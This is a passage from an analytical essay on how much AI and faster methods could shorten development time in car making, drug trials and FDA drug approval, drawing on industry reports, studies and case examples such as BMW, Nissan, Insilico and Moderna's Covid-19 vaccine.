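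Total lead time doesn't capture all of the progress, however. Fujimoto (1997), in *Shortening Lead Time through Early Problem Solving*, reports that some Japanese firms cut the engineering stage from about 30 months to 20 or less by finding problems earlier. They used much of this gain to choose the styling later, when they knew more about what customers wanted, rather than to shorten the whole project.

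### Crash tests without prototypes

Crash simulation software divides a car's body into many small elements and calculates how each one deforms. BMW used such simulations to develop the 6 Series Gran Coupé without crash prototypes, according to Dassault Systèmes (2020), which sells simulation software. BMW had first compared simulations with real tests until the two agreed closely. Engineers then revised the design on the computer until it met every crash target.

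Carmakers normally make cheap temporary tools first and use them to build prototypes. BMW skipped this stage and went straight to hardened production tools. Its early production cars performed much as predicted in physical crash tests. Skipping prototypes saves more than the testing time, because each prototype crash also requires making tools, parts and a finished car. But the first physical test now comes after the expensive tools are made, so a wrong prediction costs far more to correct. The approach suits kinds of crash that engineers have already simulated and tested many times.

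AI has since sped up some calculations far more than physical tests. Ars Technica's *From 15 hours to one minute* (2026) describes a development task at General Motors (GM) that became 900 times faster. Tech Digest reports that AI helped Nissan shorten a programme of tests on chassis bolts from six months to five, making it 1.2 times as fast.

### If design took no time

The die figures give a rough estimate of how much a whole project could speed up if design were faster. At Japanese firms in the late 1990s, 16 to 17 months passed between casting the dies for the side of the body and selling the first car. Western firms took 24 months. If everything before the casting took no time, projects could go 2.7 times faster at Japanese firms and 2.3 times faster at Western firms.

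That is too generous, because part of the earlier period goes into getting prototype parts from suppliers and testing them. The table's six months for this is a guess, and its 55 months for a Western project is the low end of the range.

| | Japanese firms (months) | Western firms (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole project | 45 | 55 |
| Casting of body dies to first sales | 16.5 | 24 |
| Prototype parts and tests before that (assumed) | 6 | 6 |
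| Design work | 22.5 | 25 |
| Whole project with design 10 times faster | 24.75 | 32.5 |
| Whole project with instant design | 22.5 | 30 |
| Speedup ceiling | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The period after the casting also includes work inside the company, such as preparing the factory, so better software could raise the maximum speedup somewhat. Nissan's finance chief, Jérémie Papin, gives a lower minimum of about 12 months for the "incompressible time" between a digital model and physical production, according to TechSpot's summary of a Financial Times article. That would allow a maximum speedup of 4.6 times for a project that used to take 55 months, as Nissan's did, but only 2 times for one that already takes 24 months.

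Many Chinese carmakers already develop a car in less than the 22.5 months that a Japanese firm in the 1990s would have needed even if design had been instant. They can't have done this through faster design alone, so they must also have shortened tooling, parts supply or testing.

### How Chinese carmakers got below two years

Engineers told the Chinese news outlet LatePost that Chinese carmakers generally need 18 to 24 months to develop a new model on an existing platform, the underlying structure that several models share (Li, Guo and Zhao, 2026, *解密“速成车”*, a report on "fast-tracked cars"). An all-new petrol car used to take three to six years.

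McKinsey's *Automotive product development* reports that China's new electric-car makers take about 24 months to develop a car, compared with 40 to 50 months at older firms. It also estimates what each change in method can save. McKinsey based the report on company announcements, outside data and interviews.

| Change | Months saved |
|---|---|
| More simulated and automated testing | 9–11 |
| Developing software separately from hardware, with updates after sale | 3–10 |
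| More parts developed in-house, closer work with suppliers | 3–4 |
| Faster tooling | 1–4 |
| Fewer models and more standard or reused parts | 1–3 |
| Quicker management decisions | 1–3 |

The savings total 18 to 35 months, but the gap is only 16 to 26, so some of them probably overlap. The list also leaves out working hours. Li and colleagues describe office staff working overtime and factory staff working in shifts around the clock, but don't estimate how many months this saves. Long hours at a toolmaker or supplier would also shorten the carmaker's wait for outside work.

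Testing is the largest item, and it is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from simulation and how much from leaving tests out. McKinsey finds that Chinese firms do 65% of their testing virtually, against 40–50% elsewhere. If the total amount of testing were the same, Chinese firms would do roughly a third less physical testing. But TechSpot reports that the consultancy AlixPartners found a larger gap in durability testing, with Chinese electric-car makers driving test cars about 600,000 km, 80% less than the 3 million km at foreign brands. Durability is only one kind of test, and the two consultancies may have looked at different firms, but the extra simulation in McKinsey's figures doesn't seem enough to explain such a large cut. Stephen Dyer of AlixPartners says that, to meet a launch date, Chinese firms may go ahead before they have finished all their checks.

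The estimate for reused parts looks low. Nissan's chief executive told InsideEVs that the company plans to cut development time from 55 months to 37 for the first car of a new family and 30 for later ones. The difference between first and later cars suggests that sharing a design saves about seven months. In the 1980s data, each additional ten percentage points of newly designed parts was associated with almost three more months of lead time. Chinese firms can save further time by copying. According to Li and colleagues, a carmaker that takes most of its core parts from the suppliers of a successful rival can finish a car in as little as a year. Such a car involves much less original development, so its short lead time is weak evidence of how fast anyone could develop something new.

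Carmakers also overlap stages of development more than they used to. Engineers told Li and colleagues about test cars with parts missing and toolmakers who start on moulds before the design is final. Renault overlapped stages to a lesser degree for its new electric Twingo, which a team in Shanghai developed in about two years. The company's previous two small electric cars took three years each, according to Autocar's *How Renault has made a new Twingo in 100 weeks*. For the Twingo, Renault's factory in Slovenia began installing production lines before the final prototypes were ready, and suppliers in China delivered prototype parts almost at once. Renault also shortened its internal waits, and the project manager, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore, said the team made technical decisions in one day, compared with a week in Europe.

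Other older carmakers have announced similar goals. GM wants to develop all-new platforms in two years instead of four or five, using AI, simulation and parallel work, according to Cheshi's *通用也要做“速成车”* (2026), on a Chinese car website. Suzuki aims to develop vehicles in 24 months by the end of the decade (Vimal, *Suzuki targets 24-month vehicle development to match China's pace*, 2026). Honda wants to halve development time, costs and workloads from their 2025 levels, partly with AI (The Straits Times, *Japanese carmakers to cut development times to counter Chinese rivals*, 2026). Most of the cars covered by these targets don't exist yet.

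Chinese regulators are trying to restore some of the waiting. Gasgoo's *Chinese Solutions Going Global* (2026) reports that four government departments began a campaign in late August 2026 against fast-tracked cars that skip checks. A draft rule of 10 October would require at least 30,000 km of reliability tests and at least a year of climate tests, covering two winters and a summer. The Twingo took nine months from concept to prototype, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Under the draft rule, a car developed at that pace would take at least 21 months to go on sale, because faster engineering wouldn't shorten the year of climate tests. If the prototype were ready in March, testing might have to wait for the next winter, unless the rule lets carmakers test in the southern hemisphere.

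### Taking the supplier's step in-house

McKinsey estimates that developing more parts in-house saves Chinese carmakers three or four months, because they have fewer suppliers to choose, negotiate with and coordinate. In the 1980s study, however, the fastest firms left most of the detailed engineering to suppliers, and doing another 20 percentage points of a project's engineering in-house was associated with about eight more months of lead time.

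Suppliers add engineers as well as waiting time, which may explain the difference. Japanese carmakers were short of engineers, and their suppliers were capable and could work in parallel with them. Later, when the carmakers wanted to settle the design of connected parts sooner, they brought the suppliers' engineers into their own offices. Nobeoka and Fujimoto report that one company had more than 1,600 of these "guest engineers". Hosting them shortens the wait for an answer without the expense of buying the supplier. If AI makes engineering work plentiful, carmakers will need outside engineers less, and the waits that come with them will be harder to justify.

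Boom Supersonic, an American company developing a supersonic airliner, went further and bought its own metal 3D printer. Its chief executive, Blake Scholl, describes the purchase in *Vertical Integration*. The best quote for the turbine blades of Boom's first prototype engine was $1 million for one set, with delivery in six months. Printing a blade takes about 24 hours. A suitable printer cost around $2 million, and the seller could deliver it in a couple of weeks. According to Scholl, Boom had worked through several versions of the design before the supplier's first set would have arrived.

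Owning a printer brings costs beyond its purchase price. According to Boom Supersonic's *Turning Powder Into Power*, parts can warp or fail halfway through a print, so Boom often runs trial prints first, and it needs special equipment to shake unused powder out of the blades' narrow channels. Boom also pays for the printer when it stands idle, but that spare capacity lets it avoid the queue at a supplier who keeps every machine busy.

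Keeping spares is sometimes a cheaper remedy. Boom's test aircraft used small actuators, devices that helped move its control surfaces, which cost $60,000 each and took 52 weeks to replace. After engineers broke two of them, only one spare remained, and the team became so careful that it spent two weeks reviewing a single test plan. Scholl estimates that this delayed the project by six weeks. At the programme's running cost of about $60,000 a day, the delay cost roughly $2.5 million, enough to buy 42 spare actuators. The supplier's long lead time slowed Boom's work even though the team never had to order a replacement.

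## Drug development: laboratories, trials and patients

A drug usually takes more than ten years to get from an idea to an application for approval, and most of that time passes after chemists have finished designing it. Some of the delay comes from waiting for ethics committees, hospitals and patients to respond, and some comes from the time biological processes take.

### From target to application

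Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They test the best candidate in animals, then in people. Phase I trials check safety and dose in a small group, often healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III tests it in a larger group, usually against a placebo or the standard treatment.

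| Step | Typical duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of a target and a molecule | 4.5 years | Mostly work, with some biology in cell and animal experiments |
| Animal safety tests | 1 year | Mostly biology |
| Permission to start human trials | 30 days in the United States | Response wait |
| Ethics approval | 50 to 138 days | Response wait |
| Choosing hospitals, contracts and budgets | 31 weeks per Phase II or III trial | Mostly response waits |
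| Recruitment | 16 months per trial | Response wait, for patients and their doctors |
| Treatment and follow-up | Weeks to years | Biology |
| Gaps between phases | About 20 months per drug | Internal decisions, funding and preparation of the next trial |

The first two durations are industry estimates by Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*. The range for ethics approval comes from Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*

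Before a hospital can treat its first trial patient, it has to agree a contract and a budget with the company. A Tufts University survey, reported in CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD* (2018), found that start-up took 31.4 weeks on average, a month longer than ten years earlier, and that activities such as these negotiations took up 61% of that time. Much of this time seems avoidable. *Accelerating Study Activation* (2025), from WCG, a company that sells trial services, reports that activation takes 9.4 months at academic centres and hospitals but 4.8 months at independent sites. Another Tufts survey, *Assessing Study Start-up Practices, Performance, and Perceptions*, found that sites a company had used before started faster than new ones.

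Recruitment can also go faster if a company opens more sites, helps doctors find suitable patients or relaxes its entry criteria. But average recruitment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), by an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) reported that the gaps between phases added 17 months per drug in 2024, and *Global R&D Trends 2026* (IQVIA Institute, 2026) reports another three months for 2025.

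How long treatment and follow-up take depends on the endpoint, the outcome the trial measures. If the endpoint is survival at five years, the trial can't finish until five years after the last patient joins. To finish sooner, the company has to choose another endpoint and persuade the regulator to accept it.

### The speedup ceiling

For drugs approved between 2011 and 2020, Phase I took 2.3 years, Phase II 3.6 and Phase III 3.3, according to figures cited in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Together, the three phases took about 110 months. Adding 1.3 years for the regulator's review gives the whole time from first trial to approval, so the phase figures must already include the gaps between phases.

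The table below divides those 110 months on the assumption that each of the three trials takes the average 16.3 months to recruit. Site start-up has no separate row because most of it happens during the gaps or while the first sites are recruiting.

| | Original (months) | Instant work before human trials | Recruitment, start-up and gaps halved as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 66 | 0 | 0 |
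| Recruitment | 49 | 49 | 24.5 |
| Gaps, including site start-up | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Treatment, follow-up and the rest | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Total | 176 | 110 | 75.5 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Even if everything before human trials took no time, a drug would reach the regulator only 1.6 times sooner. That figure is generous, because side effects take time to appear in animals. If animal tests still took a year, the speedup would fall to 1.4 times. Halving the waits without any improvement in the laboratory would give a speedup of 1.2 times.

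These numbers are rough. Phase I trials are small and probably recruit faster than average, which would leave less to gain from faster recruitment. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says traditional discovery takes 2.5 to 4 years, which would also lower the ceiling. But a different sample gives a similar result. For nine biological drugs from American start-ups, *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports a median of 13.5 years from first financing to approval and 7.9 years from Phase I to approval, a ratio of 1.7.

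### What AI speeds up in the laboratory

Hebenstreit and colleagues divided a biomedical research project into nine tasks: reviewing the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval, running the experiments, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and publishing it. They classed running the experiments as physical and the other eight tasks as cognitive. They collected 20 speedups from 16 publications and estimated that current AI makes both kinds of task about 2 times faster. Advanced future systems might make physical tasks 25 times faster and cognitive tasks 100 times faster.

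The high speedup figures come from narrow tasks, and some measure throughput. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a chemist who needs half a day for each. But it handled 16 samples in parallel, so a single experiment didn't become 40 times faster. Larger projects gained much less. One protein-engineering project using AI and robots might have taken one to two weeks under ideal conditions, but it took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual 6 to 12 months. A company that runs an automated laboratory claims to produce data 90 times faster, yet its customers' time to publication only halved, from two years to one.

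Hebenstreit and colleagues applied the estimates to a hypothetical project with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of physical work and 3 months of biology that nothing can shorten. With current AI, the project would take 19.5 months instead of 36. At the maximum speeds, it would take 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup, and 3 of those months would be biology.

That tenfold figure assumes that ethics committees and journals also work 100 times faster. The same paper reports at least 50 days on average for ethics approval and 199 days from preprint to publication. If those two waits stayed as they are, the project would take 11.7 months and the speedup would be only 3.1-fold. Ethics approval holds up research, but publication doesn't always, since colleagues can read the preprint. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study, though reviewers spend about six hours on each report, so it could be much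 faster.

Eight senior biomedical researchers compared the estimates with projects they had led, which had lasted 72 months on average. All seven who answered the question about experiment design thought the maximum speedup was too high, and seven of eight thought the same about running experiments and forming hypotheses. They found large gains more plausible for ethics approval, writing and publishing, though opinions varied. One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had to measure an effect three months after treatment. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to limit progress at least moderately. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but they doubted the speedups for the steps where the evidence for very large gains is weakest.

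If AI speeds up forming hypotheses more than testing them, untested ideas will pile up. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to check the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is the furthest along in development among drugs for which AI both picked the target and designed the molecule. The company says it usually reaches a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months.

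| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Insilico selects the candidate, after about 18 months |
| Early 2022 | Phase I begins |
| April 2023 | Phase IIa begins in China |
| November 2024 | Insilico announces the Phase IIa results |
| July 2026 | Insilico announces the start of Phase III |

Patients in the Phase IIa trial took the drug for 12 weeks, but 39 months passed between the trial's launch, reported by GEN, and the announcement of the next trial. The first 19 months, up to the results reported by AJMC (2024), were spent recruiting 71 patients at 22 sites, treating them and analysing the data. Another 20 months passed before Phase III began, even though Insilico skipped a larger Phase IIb trial, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Raising money may explain part of this second gap, since the company was preparing to list its shares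 in Hong Kong at the time. The gap used up much of the one to three years that AI had saved in discovery.

The results were encouraging. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. With 71 patients in four groups, the difference could still be partly due to chance. Phase III will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks, so even if all of them had joined on the first day, the trial would run until July 2027.

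Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib is closer to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed it with physics simulations and machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. Late-stage trials began in late 2023, and the US regulator should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In one trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% of those on a rival drug. Doctors can tell quickly whether a psoriasis treatment works, yet more than three years will have passed between the start of late-stage trials and the decision.

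Other AI drugs are further behind. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS failed to get past an early trial. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, had no drug in human trials in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

### More candidates for the same patients

If AI makes drug candidates cheap, more of them will need testing. The biotechnology investor Bruce Booth argued in October 2026 that the extra candidates will make the industry less productive for three to five years before things improve (summarised in Pearlman, 2026, *The Power of the Gatekeeper*). He reasons that AI models learn from known biology and predict poorly outside it, so companies use them to make more drugs for targets that are already popular. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of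 the eight most popular targets. He expects these programmes to compete for animal-testing laboratories, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, and many to lose to existing treatments. Booth believes in AI for drug design and thinks patients may benefit from the competition, but he expects investors to earn less.

Competition for patients can lengthen trials. Suppose 100 people a month with a given disease are willing to join a trial, and each trial needs 300. A single trial can recruit enough patients in three months. If ten trials start together and share the patients equally, each needs 30 months. Better recruitment software may help one company find patients before its rivals, but it adds few patients to the total.

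It isn't clear whether the expected surge in drug candidates has begun. *Uneven Frontiers*, by Formation Bio, a company whose business is speeding up trials, shows the number of drugs in development doubling while American approvals stayed near 50 a year. But by the start of 2026 the number in development had fallen by 3.9% to 22,940, the first drop since the mid-1990s, according to BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades*. So far, AI may have changed which drugs companies develop more than how many they develop.

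Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about medical regulation, argues more broadly in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) that regulation and the practical work of running trials limit medicine more than a shortage of intelligence does. Trials take about seven years and cost over a billion dollars per drug, and faster laboratory research reduces neither figure. Scientific tools have improved enormously since 1960, yet the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for decades. The scientists who made a personalised gene-editing treatment for one baby know how to treat others, but manufacturing costs, partly due to regulation, make this difficult. Teslo also notes that trials produce human data that could improve AI models, so slow trials delay those improvements too.

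The falling number of drugs per dollar is strong evidence that better tools aren't enough, although it measures cost more than time, and new drugs also have to beat ever better old ones. The time figures above support Teslo's point about running trials more clearly than the point about regulation, because permission and ethics approval take a few months, while recruitment and gaps take almost six years. Regulation also has an indirect effect, because regulators' demands help determine how many patients a trial needs and how long it follows them.

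Investors who specialise in the field largely agree about which steps take the most time. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital expects AI to help with statistics and writing up results, but much less with opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an investor in early-stage companies accepts that the cost of trials is the main cause of falling productivity, but still expects AI to produce more and better medicines.

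### Fewer failures and earlier answers

Better drug candidates could relieve the crowding if fewer of them failed. About 12% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, according to *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026). The first row of this table uses round success rates that give the same 12%, and 60% of the drugs that pass Phase II in that row win approval.

| | Phase I success | Phase II success | Phase I trials per approved drug | Phase II trials per approved drug |
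|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional candidates | 50% | 40% | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Safer molecules | 75% | 40% | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Safer molecules and better targets | 75% | 60% | 3.7 | 2.8 |

So far AI drugs look like the second row. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that 75% of AI-assisted drugs from small companies passed Phase I, well above the rate for comparable drugs, but that they did no better in Phase II. An earlier Boston Consulting Group analysis, which Pearlman cites, found pass rates of 80–90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. Both samples are small. The pattern makes sense, because a well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe but won't help patients if its target has little to do with their disease. If companies start as many Phase I trials as before, 50% more drugs will pass and join the queue for Phase II patients.

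Companies might also drop weak candidates before testing them. Beasley describes simulated trials on virtual patients, which can take a month or less. Two months before a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy failed in a real trial, the start-up BioinvestGPT predicted that it would bring no significant benefit. Five of the start-up's six forecasts were right, which is promising, but six forecasts are too few to show how often such simulations would reject a drug that works.

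Even a perfect filter for drugs that will fail wouldn't speed up the trials of a drug that succeeds. It would free patients and trial sites for other drugs, and a disease with no treatment might get one sooner if companies didn't first spend years on failed attempts.

Biomarkers, measurements such as a protein in the blood or the size of a tumour, can shorten trials. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports that the cancer drug adagrasib took only 2.9 years from its first trial to its marketing application, compared with a median of 7.2 years for the drugs studied. The US regulator accepted tumour shrinkage as the endpoint, without waiting to see how long patients lived. When trials are that short, speeding up laboratory work helps more. If discovery and animal tests took the usual 66 months, making them instant would make the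 whole path 2.9 times as fast, instead of 1.6 times.

Adagrasib was exceptional. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* estimates that this kind of accelerated approval typically saves about three years. But among the rare-disease drugs in the other study that already had fast-track or breakthrough status, those with accelerated approval took 7.2 years, the same as those that only had a faster final review. A biomarker can also mislead. In 2008 the US regulator approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, then withdrew that approval in 2011 after further trials failed to show that patients lived longer. AI could help find biomarkers that predict survival, but proving that they do requires trials that measure survival.

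### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that these waits can shrink. Moderna's took 11 months, compared with about four years for the mumps vaccine, the fastest vaccine before Covid-19.

| Date | Moderna's vaccine |
|---|---|
| 10–11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design |
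| 16 March | First volunteer in Phase I |
| 29 May | Phase II begins |
| 27 July | Phase III begins |
| 22 October | Phase III has enrolled all its 30,000 volunteers |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for emergency authorisation |
| 18 December | The US regulator grants it |

Designing the vaccine took days because researchers had spent years on the technology and on related coronaviruses. The time saved in the trials was more surprising. Moderna went from its first volunteer to its application in 8.5 months, compared with about 110 for an ordinary drug. It started Phase II while it was still following its Phase I volunteers, and started Phase III before Phase II was complete, so there were no gaps between phases. Recruitment took three months. Safety standards still required some waiting. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the regulator wanted at least half of them followed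 for two months after the second dose. Those periods account for about three of the four months between the start of Phase III and the application.

Companies also made doses before knowing whether the vaccines worked. Lurie and colleagues (2020) explained in *Developing Covid-19 Vaccines at Pandemic Speed* that developers would have to take many steps in parallel and accept the financial risk. Governments carried much of that risk. The United States committed almost $1 billion to Moderna's development work and another $1.5 billion for 100 million doses before the Phase III results. Pfizer paid for its own share of development, but it had a $1.95 billion American order that depended on authorisation, and its partner BioNTech had German government money. Some of these investments failed. For example, the United States pledged up to $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca's vaccine but never authorised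 it.

High infection rates, which no organisation could have arranged, shortened Phase III for Covid-19 vaccines. A vaccine trial has to wait until enough volunteers fall ill to compare the two groups, and Moderna had planned for 151 cases. People on placebo fell ill at a rate of 56.5 per 1,000 a year (Baden et al., 2021, *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine*). At that rate, a fully enrolled trial collects 151 cases in about two months. At a tenth of that rate, it would have needed 20 months, or ten times as many volunteers to finish as quickly. Researchers testing two Ebola vaccines in Liberia in 2015 had planned for about 28,000 volunteers, but the epidemic faded, so they stopped at 1,500 and could not measure how well the vaccines protected people.

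Few other projects have had all these advantages. A cancer or dementia trial can't collect its results in two months, however many patients join. Building a factory early makes sense for a vaccine that a government has promised to buy, but a company that did so for every drug entering human trials would waste the money about seven times out of eight. Trial sites and regulators also gave Covid-19 work priority, which they can't do for everything at once. The gaps between other drugs' trials peaked at 32 months per drug in 2022, which Roland attributes to the pandemic.

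Faster start-up and recruitment don't always need that much money, however. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested existing drugs on hospital patients with Covid-19, treated its first patient nine days after researchers drafted the plan. It used one short protocol across the national health service and collected little data beyond what doctors needed. Within about 100 days it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. The trial was helped by having many patients and an endpoint of death within 28 days, but its simple paperwork would suit trials for slower diseases too.

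## Drug approval: the regulator's queue

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works, that its benefits outweigh its risks and that the factory can make it reliably. The review takes about a year, far less time than the trials before it. But a government can change this wait more directly than most other waits in research and development, and the United States has done so twice. In 1992 Congress made companies pay for more reviewers, and in 2025 the FDA promised a few companies an answer within one to two months.

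### From application to decision

The FDA has up to 60 days to check that an application is complete enough to review, and can refuse to file one that isn't. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists then work through the data and send the company questions. Inspectors may visit the company's factories, and the FDA sometimes consults an outside committee. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter", a rejection that lists what the company has to fix.

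The FDA aims to decide on standard applications within 10 months and on priority applications within 6. Priority applications are for drugs that could significantly improve treatment. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods start after an initial 60-day check, so the targets are 12 and 8 months from submission.

These targets cover one review cycle, which can be much shorter than the total time to approval. If the FDA rejects a new drug after 12 months, the company takes 8 months to fix its factory, and the second review takes 6 months, approval takes 26 months even though the FDA met both deadlines. *Threat From Within*, a consultant's column in Clinical Leader, reports that 74% of rejection letters between 2020 and 2024 cited manufacturing or quality problems. AI can catch a gap in the paperwork before the company applies, but repairing a production line takes physical work.

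### The 1992 user-fee law

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay the FDA in exchange for faster reviews, and the FDA agreed to deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* explains that the agency can spend the fees only on reviewing drugs, and that they must add to its existing budget for that work.

GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the fees had paid for more reviewers and that approval times had fallen for both standard and priority drugs. The median approval time for standard drugs fell by a factor of 1.9, from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, while the review staff grew by a factor of 1.8, from about 1,300 to about 2,300.

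The law doesn't explain all of the speedup, because approvals were already getting faster. Applications submitted in 1987 took 33 months on average, and those submitted in 1992 took 19. Analysts also disagreed about the cause. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, listed rival explanations, including new incentives for the agency and political pressure. It saw little evidence that budgets had affected review times before the fees were introduced.

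A study by researchers at the University of Michigan and Harvard found that the fee programme itself had made no difference to approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). But the study also found that reviews became about 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff, however they were funded. That rate can't hold for large increases, since 1,000 extra staff would then save 33 months, more than the whole process took in 1993. Still, the result supports treating the FDA as a queue, because more reviewers shortened the wait and the fees were one way to pay for them.

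GAO found drawbacks for the FDA. A smaller share of its funds went to other activities, and its reviewers had more work, less training and higher turnover.

### Deadlines and safety

Critics worried that reviewers under time pressure would miss dangers. In *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, a statement for the consumer group Public Citizen, Peter Lurie (2002) pointed to a rise in safety withdrawals since the law. He also cited a 1998 survey in which FDA reviewers said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years.

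The size of the rise depends on the years compared. GAO found that about 3.1% of drugs approved in the eight years before the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% in the eight years after it, a difference of one withdrawal per 250 approvals. But the rate was 1.6% for drugs approved in 1993–1996 and 5.3% for those approved in 1997–2000. A few withdrawals can change these rates a lot. If the FDA approves 35 new drugs a year, one withdrawal changes a four-year rate by 0.7 percentage points.

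As a rough comparison, *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 were later withdrawn, and it cites an American figure of 2.9%. The Canadian rate didn't change over the period, but that doesn't prove that approval standards held steady. Canadian reports of side effects grew much faster than prescriptions, so monitoring may have improved while the checks before approval became weaker.

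A more direct test compares drugs by how close to the deadline the FDA approved them. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the two months before deadlines. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal compared with drugs approved at other times. That estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA officials disputed some of the data.

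A later study, cited by the consumer group CSPI (2026), found 38% more safety-related label changes among drugs that went through the FDA's expedited programmes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because some of these programmes also accept earlier evidence of benefit, and the drugs treat more serious diseases.

The evidence of harm is stronger for last-minute decisions than for short reviews in general. The 1992 law introduced both deadlines and extra reviewers, but only a deadline gives reviewers a reason to stop checking early. When Congress renewed the law in 2002, it included money to double the staff who monitor drugs after approval, to 200, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace*.

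### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher that would cut a drug's review to one or two months. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists the goals a drug can serve to qualify, such as meeting a large medical need, lowering costs or moving production to the United States. Approval standards officially stay the same, but RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, relayed an Associated Press report that reviewers heard they could skip some steps.

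The promised time leaves out part of the process. Companies send manufacturing data and the proposed label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, according to FDA's *The Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*. The *CNPV Dashboard* (2026), an independent tracker, allows 14 to 21 days for the filing check and 30 to 60 days for the review. The plan therefore takes 104 to 141 days from the first documents to the decision.

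The table shows the recorded times for five early approvals. Dates for the last column come from CSPI, which opposes the programme.

| Drug | Approved | Time on the FDA's clock | Days since voucher award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR (antibiotic) | 9 December 2025 | About two months | 54 |
| Hernexeos (lung cancer) | 26 February 2026 | 44 days from filing | 112 |
| Tecvayli with Darzalex (blood cancer) | 5 March 2026 | 55 days from filing | 80 |
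| Wegovy, higher dose (obesity) | 19 March 2026 | 54 days from submission | 133 |
| Foundayo (obesity) | 1 April 2026 | 50 days from filing | 146 |

The antibiotic's time comes from Reuters (2025), the filing date for Hernexeos from FDA (2026) and the Wegovy figure from Eglovitch (2026), in *This Week at FDA*. By the FDA's count, all five met the target. The first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the award, according to CSPI. That average isn't a good measure of review time either, because some companies hadn't applied when they got a voucher, and one drug was approved three days after its award, so it must have been under review already.

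The approval time for Foundayo, Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill, depends on when the count starts. The FDA advertised 50 days in *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026). According to its approval letter, however, the agency received the application on 20 January, 71 days before approval, and the company had announced its submission on 18 December, 104 days before approval. Even measured from receipt, the review took about a fifth of the time allowed, as the official deadline was 20 January 2027.

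Other reviews ran late. The FDA took four months to reject bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026). Reuters reported that reviewers had doubted whether one of the trial's measures, pain-free time in the sun, was statistically sound. Reviewers also delayed Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield after reports of serious side effects and a death. Health policy professor Holly Fernandez Lynch said the FDA's willingness to delay was a very good sign.

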